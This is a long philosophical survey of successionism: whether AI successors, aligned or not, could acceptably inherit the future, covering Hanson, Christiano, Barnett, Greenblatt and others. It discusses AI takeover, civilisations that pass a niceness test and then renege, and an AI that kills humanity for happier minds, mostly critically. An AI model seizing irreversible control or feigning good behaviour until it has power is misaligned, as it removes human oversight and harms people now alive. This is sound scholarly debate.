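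Hanson compares the fear of AI to a proposal that nobody should leave Earth, because people in space might one day outnumber those on Earth and kill them. There are no people living in space yet, and any who ever do will be our descendants as much as the people on Earth will be.

But a fear can be an evolutionary mistake without being a moral one, because natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, even if everyone involved is miserable. The definition of genes is also so broad that even the AI behind Soares's unfeeling puppet shows counts as our descendant, because it learned from human text. The space analogy has a similar weakness, because we assume the people on the rockets would be conscious and would love their children. Hanson's case depends on his prediction that AIs will share our values and pass them on, and calling them descendants adds little to that.

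### Fear of any changed future

Another of Hanson's arguments doesn't depend on AIs inheriting our values. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (Hanson, 2023), he claims that future humans were never going to be aligned with us either. He says human cultures are very plastic and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, which he expects to rise more than fifty-fold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, culture would change as much in a thirty-year generation as it now would in 1,500 years. Our grandchildren might then find our values as foreign as we find those of the sixth century, and might be more powerful than us while we were still alive.

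Hanson thinks the most dramatic fear about AI, that a single system will rapidly improve itself and take over, differs from replacement by human descendants in three main ways. The descendants are made of metal and mathematics instead of flesh. The change is faster, which he finds implausible. And a single AI is less likely than a whole world of them to respect the property of obsolete humans. One reader commented that "all humans die" seemed to be an important difference too. Hanson asks people who make this sort of distinction how sure they are that human descendants would be far less likely to kill their elders in a world changing that fast.

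He also reports that most of his respondents expect even unaligned humans to share far more of what they value, but can't explain why. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts an exchange in which someone called Katja gives Hanson an explanation. She thinks instrumental values change a lot while core ones, such as experiencing happiness, change little. She also thinks AI could have any values at all, whereas humans are perhaps limited by their particular biology. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be.

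The anthropological evidence is weaker than it looks, because every culture anthropologists have studied consisted of people with human bodies, who felt pain and raised children. The variety among these cultures shows how much values can differ within those limits, but not that an AI would have the same limits. But humans may not always have them either, if they learn to redesign their own brains.

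Hanson returned to the subject in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), his response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He paraphrases them as claiming that knowing a mind came from natural selection or training tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. Natural selection also produced human minds, so if the claim is true, it should make us less sure what our own descendants will want.

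If AI and our human descendants are about equally likely to abandon our values, it is inconsistent to fear only AI on that ground. But pointing this out doesn't make either future better, and someone convinced that the risks are similar could reasonably start worrying about both. Hanson dreads that reaction because he thinks voters who saw the future clearly might stop one change after another until progress ended. He believes most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them. If those changes were nevertheless good on balance, the record gives some reason to accept the next one.

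This record is hard to extend to AI because past generations could seldom do anything irreversible. We entrust the future to our children partly because they can't fix their values permanently, and because their own children can correct many of their mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 10% chance of taking a disastrous turn. If the next generation has a 90% chance of undoing it, about one generation in ten will live with a disaster, however long history lasts. If a disaster is permanent, the chance of avoiding one for twenty generations is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

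A superintelligence in control of the future might be able to make its values permanent, so trusting it would be a much bigger step than trusting children. The same is true of humans with that much power. This argument therefore counts against giving anyone, human or AI, irreversible power, and is weaker against a world of many AIs that keep one another in check.

A defender of the argument from descent can add that humans have made moral progress by reasoning about their social instincts, and that a machine with both the reasoning and the instincts could do the same. But somebody would first have to work out what those instincts are and how to build them in. This argument supports welcoming only a particular kind of AI, as does Christiano's suggestion that some AIs might be good successors even with aims of their own.

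### Legacy and the meaning of present lives

John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, asks what successors could do for us. He starts from two thought experiments by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. In the first, you will live a full life, but you know that a catastrophe will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks this knowledge would make much of what you do now less valuable. Looking for a cure for cancer, for example, has little point if nobody will be alive to need it. In the second, all humans are infertile, so the people now alive are the last. Scheffler expects despair here too, even though no one's friends or children die early. Scheffler infers that the worth of our lives depends partly on other people coming after us, including strangers.

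Danaher accepts this but denies that those who come after us must be human. He thinks they need only think and value roughly as we do and carry on our projects in science, art and morality. He tests this by rerunning the doomsday case with a next generation of artificial beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and finds their destruction about as dismaying. He admits that the rest of his argument is unlikely to persuade readers who don't share Scheffler's reactions.

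He then argues that artificial offspring could continue the chain better than biological ones. They could survive long journeys between the stars, where humans would need food, oxygen and protection from radiation. They would escape many diseases, and women would not have to carry them. They might not even need to feel pain, if some other warning system protected them from damage.

These advantages are hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. More robust beings can carry on our projects for longer, but their lives resemble ours less. Danaher defines the "collective afterlife" as human-like lives that continue after our deaths in conditions roughly equivalent to our own, and a painless, almost ageless life in interstellar space hardly fits that definition. He partly recognises the problem in a footnote, where he calls it very important that artificial offspring not differ drastically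 from us. Their abilities should be within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, which excludes superintelligence, since they might otherwise stop caring about our projects.

He isn't proposing replacement, either. He would let biological reproduction continue alongside the creation of artificial offspring, and he claims only that we have some reason to create them, which other considerations might outweigh. He responds to the danger from machines smarter than humans by saying that we should proceed with care.

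So the argument from legacy doesn't support welcoming an AI that drops our projects. If Scheffler is right, it adds to the case against such an AI. A person who expected one to take over next century would have the same reason to despair as someone who expected an asteroid strike, and her life would already have lost some of its value.

### Successors as insurance

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want successors only as a fallback. They regard human extinction as a great loss, perhaps a cosmic one. Following the philosopher Guy Kahane, they reason that if nothing of value exists beyond the Earth, the end of life here might be the end of value in the universe. But if something like climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable and left enough time to prepare, they would build humanoid robots to preserve some of what was valuable about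 us. Each robot could learn to imitate a particular person, as the robot Klara learns to imitate a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*.

These robots would probably not be conscious in the way we are. Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would still have some value because they could behave morally, for instance by accepting harm for another's sake. The robots might also restart biological life from chemicals, or speed up evolution from simple organisms, until there were conscious beings again.

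Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, asks how many of us would want extra years of life as sleepwalkers, unaware of anything we did. We might gain encyclopaedic knowledge in those years, or finish a novel, but nobody would ever consciously read it. He suspects that few would want this, and for similar reasons he doubts that a world of unconscious successors would be worth much. His objection is weaker against the hope of restarting life, because the value there lies in the conscious beings who would come later.

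Walter Glannon, another commentator, wondered whether such beings would be categorically distinct from us. Lavazza and Vilaça replied by citing a study in which GPT-4 closely resembled human participants in its personality profile and in its behaviour in tests of trust and cooperation. This is weak evidence, since a system trained on human writing would probably give human-like answers whatever its inner workings. Lavazza and Vilaça think that advanced language models could easily pass one proposed test of machine consciousness, unless their training prevented it, but that a pass wouldn't settle whether they were conscious. Danaher faces the same difficulty, because he would infer that artificial offspring are sentient from their behaviour, as we do with other people. But other people also have brains like ours, which supports the inference in their case.

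Insurance of this kind is least useful against AI itself. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of artificial successors might thwart a superintelligence that had turned on humanity. Erler points out that a network able to do that should also be able to stop the superintelligence from killing us, so somebody would already have solved AI safety. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the superintelligence might itself be a "super-successor", since humans would have created and educated it and it would incorporate much of what they had been and done. Erler sees little reason to expect a system designed only as a powerful tool to have the qualities they want.

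Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that people can try to prevent human extinction while preparing artificial successors in case it happens anyway. They don't want anyone to hasten extinction to make way for those successors.

### Choosing a worthy successor

Choosing successors requires deciding what they should be like. Lavazza and Vilaça would probably give them rationality, an aversion to harming others and an appreciation of what humans appreciate, but not our antisocial tendencies. They propose that a machine-learning system should make the selection, because people disagree about such lists. Glannon asked whether beings without the "freedom to fall" would be superior to fallible humans. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that their successors would be fallible too, and would change in unpredictable ways as they dealt with one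 another and with a hostile environment. They agree with him that machine learning can't guarantee successors much better than we are. It also can't remove the moral disagreement, because the system would need some standard for a good selection, and people would disagree about that too.

Dan Faggella has more ambitious criteria. He wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It must be conscious and keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience, a process he calls autopoiesis. According to Kulveit, Faggella has described such a being as "above man as man is above rodents".

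The moral case rests mainly on consciousness, since a paperclip maximiser could keep acquiring new powers indefinitely without making anyone better off. Even the two criteria together don't guarantee a good future, because a conscious and ever-growing mind might suffer a great deal or be cruel to others. The comparison with rodents raises a further question, since many people think humans ought to treat rodents better than they do. Anyone who insists on a worthy successor has to reject an unworthy one, and so needs a way to tell them apart before it is too late to refuse.

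### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but his essay is mainly about why it spreads. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could end in catastrophe, and they also want to think well of themselves. Others feel sad about becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side, or have learned to associate technology with progress. He expects ideas that relieve these tensions to spread whether or not they are true. If successionism is right, AI developers are heroes on the right side of history, and the future will be good.

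Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to developing the most advanced AI. AI company staff attended Faggella's symposium, which is consistent with this prediction but equally consistent with the idea that people who think about AI all day find the arguments convincing. Kulveit offers a plausible mechanism and a collection of quotations, but no measurements that would distinguish between the two explanations. His account also explains the recent spread of successionism better than its origin, since Moravec's book came out in 1988, when few people could have felt guilty about building superintelligence.

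Explaining why a belief spreads doesn't refute it. If successionism would be equally popular whether it was true or false, then

P(popular | true) = P(popular | false),

and its popularity should leave our confidence in it unchanged. That is a reason to ignore how many people at AI companies hold the view, but it has no bearing on Shiller's premises.

In a comment on the essay, Richard Ngo called it bad form to psychologise one's opponents before answering their arguments, and said that one could write a similar post about AI safety. Another commenter mentioned Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI risk partly because it makes them feel they have a secret, high-stakes insight. Kulveit conceded that he should have used several different examples, but still doubted that careful reasoning explains much of successionism's spread, since almost no philosophers endorse the forms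 he discusses. Shiller, a philosopher, has argued carefully for a form of it, though with conditions that a slogan about "dumb apes" leaves out.

Kulveit puts his objections to the view itself in an appendix. He argues that humans are far from the limits of their wisdom and should improve it before deciding whether to be replaced. He also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would probably require force or trickery (the rights of people now alive are a separate question). Finally, he complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then act as if they had established that the forms we are likely to get by default are good.

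Shiller, Danaher, and Lavazza and Vilaça mainly support the modest claim, because they describe successors whose qualities somebody has chosen. The exception is Lavazza and Vilaça's remark about a super-successor, which they hedge by saying we can't know whether it would be the one we wanted. Hanson comes closest to defending the bolder claim, since he thinks we are already giving AIs the things we value. His dispute with Soares is therefore largely about what current training methods put into an AI, and whether those qualities would survive once AIs were designing their own successors.

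## The case that an AI with its own aims might still be a good successor

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano considers whether an AI might do something good with the universe even if nobody managed to align it, let alone design it to be a worthy successor. He thinks alignment is by far the most likely route to a good outcome, and treats a morally valuable unaligned AI as a plan B. He guessed that this plan would recover 25% of the expected value lost by building an unaligned AI, but thought further reflection might lower the figure to 0% or raise it above 90%.

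Christiano uses "aligned" in the same narrow sense as in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An aligned AI tries to do what people want, though it may fail, while an unaligned AI has some other aim. Elsewhere he gives the example of an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its owner likes them, when she prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned in his sense.

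One commenter replied that any AI fit to inherit the universe must share our values at some level, so a valuable "unaligned" AI would really be aligned. This is partly a dispute about words. Soares defines misaligned AI by comparing its aims with what we would ideally want, so he might have to call some of Christiano's good successors aligned. But the narrow sense of "aligned" marks a practical difference, because an AI trying to do what people want should change course when they change their minds, whereas a good successor with its own aims might not.

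### Deserving sympathy and deserving the universe

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. He mostly sets aside what would happen to people on Earth, and asks what the AI would do with all the other stars and galaxies. Suppose that the future is worth 1 with aligned AI, s with the successor and e if humanity dies out. The successor qualifies if

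s > 0.9 + 0.1e.

If extinction is worth 0, a good successor has to achieve more than 90% of the value an aligned AI would. An average of 25% for unaligned AIs could mean that a quarter of them are as good as an aligned one and the rest are worthless, or that every one achieves a quarter of the value and none is a good successor. Extinction might also be worth more than 0, since aliens could later settle our region. Another commenter pointed out that if aliens probably would settle it, an AI that spread everywhere and made nothing of value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed us all.

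Being a good successor is different from being a moral patient. An AI might be able to suffer, and so deserve our compassion, while wanting things that nobody should welcome. Similarly, we can care about a cruel man's pain without wanting him to run the country. Christiano worries that compassionate people will go from arguing that we should care about the welfare of AIs to claiming that we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do.

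He thinks an AI's preferences matter far more for the long-run future than its own experiences, because they determine what fills the universe. He also doubts that good results would arise by accident. If an AI wanted to make a certain kind of object and the objects turned out to be conscious, he would still expect little value from them, because nobody would be designing them to have good lives.

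This is also why he distrusts the comparison with children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and doing its strange analogue of maximising profit. That might be valuable in itself, but not obviously. He doesn't think either comparison is accurate enough to settle the question, but the corporate one has some basis in how people train AI. He told 80,000 Hours that it may be easier to train systems to make profits or get users to press an approval button than to help us work out what we want.

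Another problem is that developers will be able to design AIs to attract sympathy. Christiano imagines an AI with PepsiCo's aims that is much better than humans at seeming human, so that anybody who doubts it looks like a monster. He also acknowledges that humans may mistreat AIs that deserve better, and recommends compassion where we are uncertain. People can usually treat an AI kindly without giving up much, and can reconsider later, but handing it the universe would mean giving up a great deal with no way to reverse the decision.

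### A civilisation in a computer

Christiano nevertheless rejects the view, which he often meets among alignment researchers, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He starts from the golden rule. He wants to help people in extreme poverty and animals in factory farms, who can offer him little in return, largely because he would want help in their place. He feels much the same about aliens. If alignment is difficult, we may be in a similar position with an unaligned AI. We have all the power because we got here first, but using it to keep out every unaligned AI might carry a serious risk of extinction.

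He would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same distribution of possible civilisations as we did, so that it could just as easily have been in our place. Current methods don't produce AI that way, so he describes a hypothetical method that does.

1. Simulate the Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces a civilisation with roughly human intelligence.
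2. When the civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, test whether it is "nice". A nice civilisation, if it were in our position, would give control to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction.
3. If it passes, show it the real world and hand over control.

The simulated people could be less advanced than we are and still overtake us, because they would live in computers and might think about a thousand times as fast. They would also be safer from ecological disaster. They should find it easier to align any AI they built, since it wouldn't think so much faster than they did.

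If every civilisation did this, each would in effect give up its own world and receive another inside somebody else's computer. Christiano thinks this would be much better than everyone accepting a 10% chance of extinction. The test is there because some civilisations won't take part. Suppose there are 100 civilisations, half of them nice, and the others keep their worlds and accept the 10% risk. If the nice ones hand over their 50 worlds without a test, about 25 go to nice successors and 25 to the rest. The rest also keep about 45 of their own, so they end up with about 70 worlds and the nice civilisations with about 25. With a perfect test, the nice civilisations have 50 and the others about 45.

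The test has to look for a civilisation that would check that its own successor is nice, and that this successor would check the next one, and so on. A civilisation that would give its world to just anyone isn't a suitable recipient, because giving it control amounts to giving control to a random civilisation.

Christiano's argument has a version for people who care only about the effects of their choices. We might ourselves be in a simulation run to test whether we are nice. If so, being willing to hand over control could get us out. He admits that this depends on how well the simulators can judge our intentions, and on whether a civilisation could look nice and then go back on its word.

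### Directly and indirectly good successors

One commenter distinguished two kinds of good successor that the argument conflates. A directly good successor does things in our part of the universe that are good by our own values. An indirectly good successor is valuable because our willingness to hand over control here is correlated with someone else's willingness to hand control elsewhere to an AI aligned with us. This requires no communication, but it relies on updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which position it occupies.

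Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about indirectly good successors. The commenter asked whether someone who already values aliens for their own sake would count the same intuition twice by adding this decision theory, and so end up too generous. Christiano agreed that the two overlap. If decision theory explains why the golden rule seems right, the rule's appeal is weaker evidence that we value aliens for themselves.

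The distinction matters because an indirectly good successor might keep every bargain and still fill its galaxies with something we would find worthless. The test selects for fairness towards other civilisations, but a cosmopolitan wants more than that from the future. Soares draws the opposite practical lesson in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*. He suspects that a random alien species would do far worse than even unassisted humans, so he says we shouldn't just try to produce AI by a more evolution-like process.

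### Can anyone run the test?

Another commenter doubted that we could predict how the simulated civilisation would behave. A perfect simulation would have to include any simulations that the civilisation ran in turn, each with less computing power than the one above, so this method could only pass control to smaller and smaller civilisations. To avoid this, we would have to predict how aliens would act in a situation we couldn't reproduce, despite understanding very little about alien societies. The commenter thought this might be about as hard as alignment, because anyone who could make such predictions might be able to use them to align AIs produced by simulated evolution.

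Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could learn a lot about the aliens by putting them in many situations. The experimenters could show them made-up results of their own simulation project and recruit some of them to explain how their society makes decisions. He thought creating the civilisation would be far harder than judging it.

Christiano's reply seems to answer the worry about computing power better than the worry about deception. A civilisation that suspected a test would have a strong reason to behave well until it had control, and the experimenters couldn't test how it would behave afterwards. The reruns also pose a moral problem, because a sufficiently detailed rerun of evolution might contain as much animal suffering as the original. If only one civilisation in ten passed, the experimenters would need about ten reruns. Christiano hopes that less extensive simulations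 would be enough, such as simulations of particular groups making the relevant decisions.

He calls the scheme hopelessly impractical and "completely insane", so these objections don't damage it much as a proposal. He uses it to show that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and infers that there are probably many. He asks, for example, whether it would matter if the simulated planets were 10% smaller, or if a smaller population evolved over more generations. He has a weak intuition that such details make little moral difference. But many small differences can add up to a large one, and an AI trained on text is very different from an evolved civilisation. The argument shows at most that some AIs between these two would be good successors, and it doesn't settle how similar they would be to anything people will build.

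### Why the question can't wait

Christiano's best guess in 2018 was that "which AIs are good successors?" was the highest-impact question in moral philosophy. When a reader was surprised that he gave any moral philosophy such a high priority, he answered that the low priority of most moral philosophy made it easier for one question to top the list. The reader took this to mean that people can put off most moral questions until they have aligned AI to help, but might have to answer this one first. Christiano also thought people had worked on the question very little, even compared with alignment, and that it might be much easier.

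If extinction is worth 0, successful alignment is worth 1, and attempting alignment carries a probability q of extinction, then handing over to a successor worth s is better when s > 1 − q. A society that put q at 50% should accept a successor worth 0.6 and refuse one worth 0.4, so it would need to tell the two apart.

Even so, Christiano would strongly prefer aligned AI to an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, because aligned AI lets people think for longer and hand over later. He admits to being a bit scared of the topic, because it seems to give people permission to hope for the best when they will get only one chance to find out whether they were right. He still held much the same view in 2023, when he argued in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that AI might care slightly about humans, but that an AI takeover would be irreversible and probably a mistake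 even if it didn't kill billions of people.

### Barnett's case for neutrality

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, went further in a 2024 essay. He argued that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to think that aligning AIs, by which he means making them share human preferences, makes the future better at all.

1. For a total utilitarian, a being matters if it is conscious or, on another version of the view, if it has preferences.
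2. It makes no difference in itself whether those preferences are human.
3. AIs will probably satisfy their preferences whether or not people align them.
4. So alignment improves the future only if aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious, or more likely to create other beings with good lives.
5. There are only weak reasons to expect either.
6. So the value of alignment is very uncertain, and plausibly about neutral.

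Most of the dispute is about step 5. Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds, and he points out that aligned and unaligned AIs would have similar early training. A human's wish for a luxury watch seems to him no worthier than an AI's wish to make a paperclip, and either could bring conscious satisfaction, so odd goals wouldn't prevent the AIs from having good lives. He also expects AIs trained largely on human data to want roughly what that data suggests people want.

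Barnett also does not think humans are especially good at pursuing utilitarian aims. Few people are total utilitarians, and apart from having children, they mostly create conscious beings for purposes such as food. Many would like to preserve wild land that could hold data centres full of happy AIs. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs working for them were conscious would then depend mainly on whether conscious AIs were cheaper to use than non-conscious ones, as it would if AIs were in charge.

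His conclusion changes a lot with the moral view, as the table shows.

| Moral view | Value of alignment work | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism about the long-term future | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear |
| Preserving the human species for its own sake | Clearly positive | Clearly positive if AI poses any non-negligible risk to the species |
| Concern for people now alive or soon to exist | Clearly positive | Probably negative if the risk of extinction or something similar is below about one in three |

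Barnett finds the first and third views most compelling and rejects the second as a form of speciesism. So he generally supports alignment work but not campaigns to pause AI, and he supports the former mainly for the sake of people now alive. He would regard everyone's death as a terrible tragedy, but not a far worse one than billions of people dying of old age over several decades.

The figure of one in three comes from the economist Chad Jones, who modelled the trade-off between wealth and the risk of extinction. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, enough wealth can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If welfare has a ceiling, as it does in many standard economic models, even infinite wealth justifies only much smaller risks. Longer lives can justify larger risks even then, because the gain and the potential loss are both years of life. Someone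 with 40 years left would break even on a one-in-three chance of immediate death if survival gave her 60 years instead.

But people can usually choose to build AI later, rather than now or never. Suppose she waits ten years, the risk falls to 10%, and she would still live to the same age if all went well. She can then expect 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 more years, compared with 40 if she goes ahead now. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could help present people if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

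### Greenblatt's replies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Barnett in the comments about where future value would come from. He expects that, from a total utilitarian's point of view, nearly all of that value will come from beings who deliberately try to create it. A computer designed to run wonderful lives could produce far more welfare than one that happens to contain a contented worker. Most future beings would then exist because someone wanted them to have good lives, rather than because the economy needed them.

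To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 99% of computing power goes to ordinary economic activity and produces 1 unit of welfare for each percentage point, while the remaining 1% goes to altruists who produce 1,000 units. The altruists account for about 91% of all welfare. If AIs took over and none of them were altruists, total welfare would fall from 1,099 units to 100, even with an economy as large and workers as happy as before.

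Greenblatt gives several reasons to expect enough altruism among humans. The richest people already devote a large share of their wealth to what they call altruism. Some people will reflect for a long time, with advice from minds much smarter than they are. And altruists needn't be a majority. If 90% of resources belonged to people who competed for status, they might buy the best-looking stars or land on Earth, which would let the owners of the other 10% buy most of the computing power cheaply.

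Barnett replied that selfish happiness counts as much as any other kind. If an AI gives itself an extremely intense good experience, a total utilitarian shouldn't care that its motive was selfish. Greenblatt agreed that the experience would count, but said that selfish beings have no reason to create many others. Ten billion humans enjoying themselves would be a very inefficient use of a galaxy, and the same might be true of selfish AIs, depending on how many there were.

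This answers the claim that value will come mainly from consumption, but it doesn't show that AIs would be less altruistic than humans. To argue that they would be, Greenblatt relies on a prediction that thoughtful humans would largely converge on views like his, whereas present training would leave AIs with messy, specific values that might omit what he cares about. He adds that two minds can both try to create good experiences but disagree about which are best. One might easily get only a hundredth as much value from the same computer, judged by the other's standards.

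Another commenter supported him with a simple model in which there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold a random thousand of them, including yours. Your values get a weight of 1/1,000 if aligned AI weighs those thousand equally, but an expected weight of only 1/1,000,000 if an unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million. Barnett answered that the next generation of humans might not share your values either, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. The commenter expected to have much more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI.

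The model assumes that an AI's values are unrelated to ours, which Barnett denies. If there were a 50% chance that training on human data gave the AI the same thousand values, your expected weight would be about 1/2,000, which is half of what it would be under aligned AI rather than a thousandth. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of human values current training puts into an AI's goals.

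Greenblatt also pointed out an awkward consequence of Barnett's position. If humans and default AIs would both waste most of what they controlled, a total utilitarian should campaign for people to hand most resources to a carefully built successor with moral views that nearly everyone finds reasonable, rather than stay neutral about the future. She would have a strong reason to influence what AIs want, which is much of what alignment researchers hope to make possible.

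The same issue arises with Christiano's preference for keeping options open. One reader told Barnett that even if alignment is neutral in itself, humans who keep control can create other kinds of mind later. Barnett objected that this favours the values of the human species, even though one generation will replace another anyway. Greenblatt explained that the option is valuable only to people who expect whoever is in control to use it well.

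### Minds made as tools

In the arguments so far, an unconscious AI future is roughly the worst case for a total utilitarian. A commenter on Christiano's essay, who puts special weight on reducing suffering, thought an AI future could be much worse. He would be happy enough with an unaligned AI that didn't create a lot more suffering, but quoted a paper he had co-written that gives reasons to fear that unaligned AI might.

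Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, so it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence might build huge numbers of robots or software agents to work for it, and make them able to suffer if that was the most efficient way to get the work done. Indifference would be enough for this to happen, even without cruelty, because an indifferent superintelligence would have no reason to give up even a little efficiency to prevent suffering. An advanced human civilisation, by contrast, would probably contain some people who objected.

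How likely an indifferent AI is to create suffering depends partly on what suffering requires. The AI would probably create many suffering processes if very simple ones can suffer, but it might create few or none if suffering requires a special kind of self-model. Pain may also be a crude way to control intelligent workers, who can foresee damage and avoid it without being hurt. A reader of Barnett's essay made this point but still thought fear and stress might be useful even to very smart minds.

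This objection weakens Barnett's argument more than it helps Soares's. Barnett's argument requires default AIs to be conscious, but the more conscious workers there are, the more it matters whether their lives are good. A total utilitarian who is sure the AIs would be conscious but unsure whether they would be happy could reasonably prefer a universe of unfeeling machines. The objection also applies to some aligned AI because, as the commenter's paper notes, a superintelligence built to care only about humans might be just as indifferent to everyone else.

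### Where Barnett and Soares disagree

Both men reject prejudice against strange minds, and both think that an AI civilisation could be wonderful. They disagree on most of what follows.

| Question | Soares | Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter in itself what a mind is made of? | No | No |
| Would a default AI future contain much consciousness? | Probably not (odds of 1:9) | Quite likely |
| What would a default AI want? | Things with little overlap with human values | Things fairly close to the values in its training data |
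| Is it good for such an AI to get what it wants? | Only if the result is worth having | Yes for a total utilitarian, if the AI is a moral patient |
| What would people do with aligned AI? | Achieve nearly all of the future's potential | Mostly consume more themselves |

Soares and Barnett differ most obviously on consciousness, which Soares's essay describes as a fairly contingent coincidence of our evolutionary history. But settling that question in Barnett's favour wouldn't settle the dispute, because it would move most of Soares's probability from Unconscious Meh to Conscious Meh, which is still worse than Pretty Good.

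Barnett and Soares also describe conscious paperclip maximisers differently. Barnett imagines a civilisation of them, all taking satisfaction in their work. Soares mentions a sentient alien that converts galaxies into something of almost no value. A total utilitarian could accept both descriptions, because a galaxy with one satisfied mind and a vast heap of paperclips contains very little welfare compared with a galaxy of trillions of satisfied workers. So she would need to know how many minds a default AI would keep and how good their lives would be.

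The disagreement in the last row of the table is partly about what "aligned" means. Soares means an AI that pursues what we would ideally want, which might be very different from more consumption, while Barnett means one that shares the preferences people actually have. The two definitions would converge if people reflect and improve their values, as Greenblatt predicts. If they don't, Barnett could be right about the AI he describes without refuting Soares.

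The remaining disagreement is about U, the value of a default AI future divided by the value of an aligned one. Barnett argues that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to put U below 1. In an earlier exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt guessed that an unaligned AI that took over might capture 10% to 30% of the value. Barnett's own rough figure was 15%, but that included his concern for present people and communities, which a total utilitarian wouldn't weigh in the same way. Soares puts U close to 0, and somebody who feared vast numbers of suffering workers might think it negative.

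Raising the chance of alignment by ten percentage points is worth 0.1 × (1 − U), which is 0.1 if U is 0 and 0.075 if U is 0.25, as Christiano guesses. Someone who accepts his guess should therefore value alignment work nearly as much as Soares does. Their disagreement matters more if alignment looks hopeless, because only someone who expects some unaligned AIs to be much better than others has reason to spend time choosing among them.

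## The case for giving humanity's own survival special weight

Matthew Barnett would regard everyone's death as a terrible tragedy, but he sees no reason to preserve the human species for its own sake. These views are consistent because he can believe that people now alive have rights and interests that a better successor doesn't cancel, without believing that humanity as such is worth preserving even when nobody's rights are at stake.

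Mass killing and human extinction can each happen without the other. As Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. An AI that killed seven billion people would violate their rights without ending humanity. A species could also die out without any killing if its members stopped having children.

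### Killing, consent and legitimacy

Suppose an AI kills all eight billion people and fills the galaxy with a trillion happy minds. If the victims had 40 years left on average, they lose 320 billion years of life, which the successors together live in about four months. Someone who looks only at total welfare may have to approve. Most people would say the AI had no right to make the trade, just as a surgeon has no right to kill a healthy patient whose organs could save five others.

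The objection to a violent takeover can be completely impartial, like the case against the alien fleet in *Should The Future Be Human?*. It would apply equally if humans wiped out a peaceful machine civilisation and replaced it with happier humans. So someone who doesn't mind who inhabits the future can still condemn a violent takeover, even one with a very good outcome.

A total utilitarian can condemn many violent takeovers too, because she should compare them with peaceful ones. If the successors could have had the rest of the galaxy anyway, killing us gains them only the resources we would have used. But if they could get far more welfare out of those resources than we do, she might have to accept the killing.

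It may seem easier to say that the successors' happiness doesn't count, since nobody is worse off if they never exist. Philosophers call the idea that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse the intuition of neutrality. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) discusses an objection from John Broome, who calls this sort of neutrality greedy. The objection compares three possible worlds.

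| World | Welfare of people now alive | Welfare of successors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | No successors |
| B | 100 | 50 |
| C | 90 | 80 |

B and C contain the same beings, and C has more welfare, so C seems better than B. According to the intuition, B is no worse than A. But if C were worse than A, then B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. Someone who relies on neutrality may therefore be unable to say that C is worse than A, despite the harm to people now alive, though she can still say that nobody was entitled to impose C.

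People can give up some of their rights, so consent matters. At the symposium that Vox attended, a researcher from a major AI company said it was okay if humans didn't survive, because AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. He can consent only for himself. Even if 99% of the world agreed with him, 80 million people would not, and a majority has no right to vote away their lives. But requiring unanimity for everything a successor might change would be too strict, since each generation alters the culture its grandparents loved without asking them all, and later loses influence itself.

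Legitimacy is a separate matter, because a ruler can govern well without any right to rule. An AI that seized power and harmed nobody would be like a general who dissolves parliament and runs the country better than parliament did. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox essay, met a biologist at the symposium who wanted to let AI control its own evolution and ours, and who accepted that only a select group of people would make the transition. Even without knowing whether this would turn out well, one could object to a few enthusiasts making that decision. The same objection applies to a company that builds an aligned superintelligence without asking anyone.

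These rights might be less secure if successors had a higher moral status than people. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, reports speculation that enhancement could produce such beings, and that it might then be permissible to harm ordinary humans in more cases than it is now. Many people think it is permissible to kill mice in medical research, and a successor might reason the same way about us.

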